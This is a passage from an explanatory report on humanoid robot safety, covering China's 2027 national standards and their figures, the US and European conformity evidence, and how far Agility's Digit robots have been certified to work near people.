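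According to Robotics and Automation News, the framework requires a robot to freeze or slowly lower its arms, instead of thrashing about, if it loses contact with its control system or meets an unfamiliar situation. This rule targets unexpected motion and might have helped in the H1 cases. However, a framework mainly sets out which standards the country needs, so the binding details would have to come later. For a biped, "freezing" would also have to mean standing still under active control.

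The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, planning, motion control, manipulation and simulation tests. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the number of the perception standard as GB/T 48317.2, and the letters GB/T mark a recommended standard in China, not a mandatory one. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) reports several of the figures:

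| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | At most 20 ms |
| Control cycle of each joint | At most 1 ms (recommended) |
| Stable walking speed on flat ground without a load | At least 1 m/s |
| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90 percent |

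The speed limit most directly affects the safety of people nearby. The newspaper calls it a "safety red line", but also describes it as a recommendation. At 0.5 m/s, the average humanoid from earlier sections still has to take a step to stop. That speed is also too high for contact if all 66 kg of the robot count as moving mass, because the contact model for arms then gives a limit of about 0.35 m/s for a free impact on the chest.

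The control rates help a robot that is working properly correct its balance in time, but they do not limit what it does after a fault. A policy that produces bad targets 50 times a second would still meet the 20 ms requirement. The grasping figure measures usefulness more than safety. A robot that handles 60 rigid parts an hour could drop or miss six of them and still comply.

E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting on motion control, says the figures set only a minimum. E argues that the standards give an emerging industry the early guidance it needs without restricting the choice of technology. Common figures should at least make robots easier to compare.

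Mandatory safety rules are only at the proposal stage. According to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the ministry opened a consultation, running from 3 to 9 December 2026, on whether to start nine projects for mandatory standards, including mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design. The mechanical standard could become the most relevant to falls and violent movements. The ethics proposal would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators identify the machine after an accident.

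### What a maker can show today

A maker in Europe or the United States can combine several kinds of evidence, each of which covers part of the risk.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity with parts of ISO 10218 | Limits on the force, speed and reach of the arms | Walking and falling |
| Conformity with parts of R15.08 | Safe travel around a site | Loss of active balance |
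| Performance levels under ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of single functions, such as detecting a stop signal | Whether the robot stays up while it stops |
| Risk assessment under ISO 12100 | Measures against any hazard, including falls | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Field evaluation by a recognised laboratory | The condition of one machine at one site | Other sites and later versions |
| Physical barrier | Separation from people, if it can withstand a fall | People who go inside to clear a jam |

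The risk assessment has to show how the other safety measures work together. For example, a maker could use it to argue that a robot behind a strong fence doesn't need to be proven stable, because it cannot fall on anyone. Without the fence, the assessment would need data on falls that no company has published.

In the United States, a field evaluation, in which a laboratory examines equipment where the customer has installed it, can provide an outside opinion. OSHA recognises private companies as nationally recognised testing laboratories (NRTLs) and approves each for particular product safety standards. The result of a field evaluation applies only to the equipment examined, not the whole product line, and such evaluations often concentrate on electric shock and fire. A buyer therefore needs to know which standard the laboratory used and whether its tests included falls.

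Employers have to manage the remaining risks. INRS warns that some machines are sold with a declaration of conformity although their technology is not fully mature, and that safety scanners cannot handle every situation a mobile machine meets. It advises employers to study how people and goods move around the site before they buy, as well as the floor, lighting, humidity and possible obstacles. They can then put up signs, keep routes clear and train staff. The condition of the floor is especially important for a humanoid, because a biped could fall on a wet patch that a wheeled truck would cross without trouble.

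### What Digit's approvals cover

Agility has more experience with this process than most humanoid makers. According to New Market Pitch, its robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, and since early 2025 another Digit has loaded a machine that washes parts at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina. The Schaeffler robot works in a plexiglass cage, and an Agility contractor supervises it. As of mid-2026, every Digit in use worked in a cage or a separate zone because the robot could not detect people.

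According to the same tracker, Digit became the first humanoid to pass a field inspection by an OSHA-recognised laboratory in November 2025, at an online retailer's site. The tracker's source is Agility, and its entry doesn't include the name of the laboratory or the standard. The inspection evidently did not clear Digit to work among people, since the cages were still there more than half a year later.

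In 2025, Agility's Melonee Wise told an audience that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Tech Briefs reports that Wise named seven problems to solve before humanoids could leave their work cells, including safety zones, payload control and detection of people. In late 2024, Agility had promised a cooperatively safe humanoid within 18 months, but by mid-2026 it had pushed its target back to early 2027.

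Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to be that robot. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves, according to Claims Journal. The report does not mention a certificate for work without barriers.

| Item | Who assessed it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit at one customer's site | An unnamed OSHA-recognised laboratory | Not stated |
| Digit's safety functions at PL d | No outside assessor named | PL is the scale of ISO 13849-1 |
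| Digit's AI person detection | Final certification still to come in June 2026 | Agility plans checks against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 |
| Digit 5 working among people | No assessor named | ISO 25785-1 is unfinished |

On the public evidence, nobody has certified Digit 5 to work beside people without a barrier. Standards are voluntary, so it is too strong as a matter of law to say, as Oitzman did in 2025, that companies would not be able to deploy humanoids safely around people until the new standards were complete. But to deploy before then, Agility would need very good evidence on falls and missed detections, and it has published neither rate.

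The question may come up first in Europe. Agility, which has about $300 million in multi-year orders, plans to expand there from early 2027, just as the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. There will be no harmonised standard for balancing robots, so the company will have to make its own case that Digit 5 is stable enough.
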